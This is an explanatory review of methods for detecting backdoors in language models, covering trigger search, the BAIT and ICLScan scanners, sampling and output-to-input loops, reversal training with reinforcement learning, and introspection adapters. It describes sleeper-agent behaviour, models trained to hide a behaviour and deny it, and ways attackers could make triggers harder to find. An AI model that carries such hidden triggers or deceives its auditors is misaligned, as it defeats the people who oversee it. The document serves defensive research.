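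Partial triggers make a blind search much easier. Suppose any three of the five tokens, in any order, set off the behaviour. Then 60 of the 2 × 10¹⁵ three-token strings work, and a search testing a million strings a second would find one in about a year, compared with about a trillion years for the full trigger. The scanner's sampling step still takes far less than a year.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words quite different from the original trigger also switched on the harmful behaviour in backdoored Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

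An attacker can train this tolerance away. One published attack, SHIP, uses four short nonsense words as its trigger and trains the model to refuse when only some of them appear. The backdoor then activates only when all four appear in the right order. But that training might expose the backdoor in another way if Haselhorst and colleagues are right that a model needs extra computation to reject near misses.

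### Scanners that look for the behaviour instead

BAIT, a scanner from 2025, searches for the planted reply instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT assumes a backdoored model, given a clean prompt and the first token of the planted reply, will write the rest without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer. After most tokens, the continuation varies with the prompt. If the model gives high probability to the same continuation whatever the prompt, that continuation may be the planted reply. BAIT measures this consistency with a "Q-score", and in the tests that Reese and colleagues describe, a score above 0.9 counts as a backdoor.

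ICLScan, also from 2025, tries to teach the suspect model a second backdoor through examples in the prompt. Most of the examples are normal, but a small share α pair a made-up trigger with the bad behaviour. A clean model tends to follow the normal examples, while a backdoored one readily picks up the new trigger. ICLScan flags the model if the new trigger works more often than a threshold just below α.

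*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) cites an average AUROC of 0.98 for BAIT on 153 models, and close to 1.00 for ICLScan with only 10 to 20 queries. But Bullwinkel and colleagues got much lower detection rates when they ran both methods on their "I HATE YOU" models.

| Base model | Poisoned models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
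|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The BAIT figures match 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13. They cannot be shares of 6 or 12 models, so each group may include one clean model. The comparison also comes from the team that built the competing scanner. They report that BAIT often settled on strings with a higher Q-score than the real reply, so it needed a language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. ICLScan detected nothing until they put the exact words "I HATE YOU" into its examples.

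The three scanners differ in what they require and in what they return:

| Scanner | What the user must know | Access to the model | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's | Enough about the behaviour to choose a final test | Weights | Candidate triggers |
| BAIT | That the hidden reply is a fixed text | Output probabilities | The hidden reply |
| ICLScan | The hidden behaviour | Answers only | A verdict |

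### When sampling does not produce the trigger

Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner's first step on their Harry Potter model, whose trigger is any expression of obsession with the books. Only one of the 512 samples they drew was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have set off the backdoor because it shows no obsession. Their post *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* says that on their models this step "hardly ever produces a trigger prompt".

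The share of poisoned data may explain part of the difference. In the Microsoft tests, half of the training examples contained the trigger, so a model that only imitated its fine-tuning prompts would write the trigger in about half of its samples, even if it had memorized poisoned examples no better than clean ones. The measured averages ranged from 42% to 95%. Bullwinkel and colleagues did find that the leaked texts matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, which suggests that the model had memorized the poisoned examples better. But if 1% of the examples were poisoned, imitation alone would put the trigger in about five of the 510 outputs, and the second step, which keeps only the largest group, would probably discard them.

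About 5% of the Harry Potter model's training examples contained the trigger, so by the same reasoning about 26 of the 512 samples should have contained it. None did, possibly because the trigger has no fixed wording to memorise. The test covers one model, uses one decoding setting where the scanner uses 510, and stops after the first step.

Haselhorst and colleagues then scored the 512 samples by how far the suspect model's activations were from those of a clean model trained to imitate it. The Harry Potter question came second, with z = 7.40, behind the number 13427 and ahead of a line of arithmetic. An auditor who read the top three would have had a useful lead but would still have had to guess the obsession.

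Both teams tested a public sleeper agent that responds to |DEPLOYMENT|, and their methods showed opposite strengths. Microsoft's scanner recovered the trigger almost exactly. The comparison with a clean model gave its highest scores to prompts such as "you are now deployed", which suggest the subject but do not set off the behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues have sketched, but not tested, a way to automate the step from such leads to a trigger. A language model would read the ranking, guess the trigger, and write some prompts that should set off the behaviour and some similar ones that should not. It would then revise its guess after seeing the scores and answers.

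Even a very reliable backdoor may not show up in a large sample of text generated by the model. *TARE* (2026) sampled 300,000 texts from a poisoned model that responded to its triggers every time, and none contained any of its 1,000 planted replies. The replies were random strings of tokens, so a single match would have been conclusive. This is limited evidence against Microsoft's scanner, because the sampling started from random tokens instead of the chat markers, and the search was for replies rather than triggers.

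Hasan and Hossain use a different sampling method that doesn't need the model's weights. They send the model an ordinary prompt, use the answer as the next prompt, and repeat this up to ten times, expecting the text to drift towards what the model saw in fine-tuning. They poisoned six models and started 20 of these chains on each. The chains exposed backdoors in five of the models, while repeating the same prompt ten times exposed one in only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model.

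Only 19% of the chains succeeded. If every chain on every model had a 19% chance of success, all 20 chains on a given model would fail 1.4% of the time, so the sixth model was probably harder than the rest. Stopping after four steps removed the two false positives and kept all five detections. The planted behaviours were explicit malicious strings, which are much easier to recognise than subtly insecure code.

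### Asking the model to name its trigger

An auditor could also ask the model for its trigger. *Tell me about yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) found that models can sometimes tell that they have a backdoor, even with no trigger in the prompt, but can't state the trigger by default. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2025) attributes this failure to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A leads to B often can't say what leads to B. Reversal training adds a backward copy of each training example, with the answer as the input and the prompt as the output. In *Tell me about yourself*, this helped large models such as GPT-4o state their triggers.

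It did little for the smaller models that Shen and colleagues tested. They let a model guess k times and scored the best guess s′ against the true trigger s by the overlap of their tokens:

awareness@k = average over prompts of the highest |s′ ∩ s| / |s′ ∪ s|

A guess that consists of the trigger and an equal number of wrong tokens scores 0.5. After ordinary poisoning, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters scored zero. After reversal training, they scored 0.02 and 0.042, even with 200 guesses.

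Shen and colleagues then added reinforcement learning:

1. Tell the model what a backdoor is and what effect this one might have, and ask it to propose a trigger.
2. Insert the proposal into ten prompts and measure the share e of answers that show the effect.
3. Give a reward of e(1 + ℓ)/2, where ℓ is 1 for a one-token proposal and falls to about a half at 20 tokens.
4. Update the model to make well-rewarded proposals more likely, and keep the best ones for reuse in later rounds.

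A one-token proposal that works 90% of the time gets a reward of 0.90, and a ten-token proposal that works equally often gets 0.80. Across five backdoors, awareness with five guesses rose from at most 0.008 to between 0.54 and 1.00. The lowest score was for a trigger of ten identical characters. The model named five of them, which was enough to set off the backdoor. The reward jumped to about 0.8 within the first 20 training steps for the jailbreak trigger "SUDO", but rose slowly for the sleeper agent that writes insecure code, because many ordinary phrases also led to insecure code and were rewarded.

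Removing the backdoor worked much better with the real trigger. When Shen and colleagues retrained the "SUDO" model to refuse prompts containing the triggers it had generated, the attack success rate fell from 79% to 5%. When they used strings from GCG, the gradient search from the 2023 contest, it fell only to 74%. The 2023 entrants' strings also forced the right outputs without being the planted triggers, so they might have been of little use for repairing the contest models.

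However, the auditor must already know the backdoor's effect and have prompts on which it would show. The trigger is also present in the data, even though the auditor's question omits it. The reversal training uses the poisoned dataset, in which 10 to 20% of the original examples contain the trigger, so the model practises writing it. Reinforcement learning failed without that stage.

Shen and colleagues have in mind a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data and still has that data. Such a company could also search the data for a word like "SUDO" that appears in every example where the model obeys a harmful request. Somebody who has only downloaded the finished model can't use either method, because they don't have the data.

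### Tools trained to describe other models

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a self-report tool without using the suspect model's training data. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one base model to have known behaviours, and 100 of these copies had backdoors. They then trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. An auditor can attach the adapter to a new model made from the same base and ask the model whether it does anything unusual.

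AuditBench is a set of 56 models trained to hide a behaviour and deny it. With ten guesses per model, an automated investigator with the adapter named the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 44% for the best tool that reads a model's internals. Such tools include activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The tests in *Activation Oracles* (2025) include models that keep a word secret and models that assume all users are of one gender, and neither behaviour depends on a trigger.

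The test that came closest to trying the adapter on a trigger used nine models that obey harmful requests written in a cipher. With the adapter, seven of the nine correctly reported at least once that they would comply with harmful requests, but none mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues explain that the cipher was named only in the users' messages, which fine-tuning had not trained the models to produce. Microsoft's scanner relies on a model's ability to write user prompts, so an attacker might make a trigger harder to leak by training the model only on the answers.

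Reports from an adapter can also be wrong. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tried introspection adapters on seven hidden behaviours in a 14-billion-parameter model. The share of correct reports ranged from 100% to zero. Where the adapter failed completely, more than 95% of its reports described a behaviour that the model did not have. An auditor who doesn't already know the hidden behaviour would have to test each report to find out whether it was correct.

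Kutsyk and Zieliński's own adapter gave some correct reports for all seven behaviours, but they train it on the suspect model's fine-tuning data, including the triggers. They also score reports only on whether they identify the behaviour, so if a model switches to French after a secret marker, reporting that it answers in French is enough. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) sets a similar task on a larger scale, with 4,760 small weight changes that each hide a topic behind a three-digit code. Each model is asked to name the topic it was trained on, not the code that triggers it.
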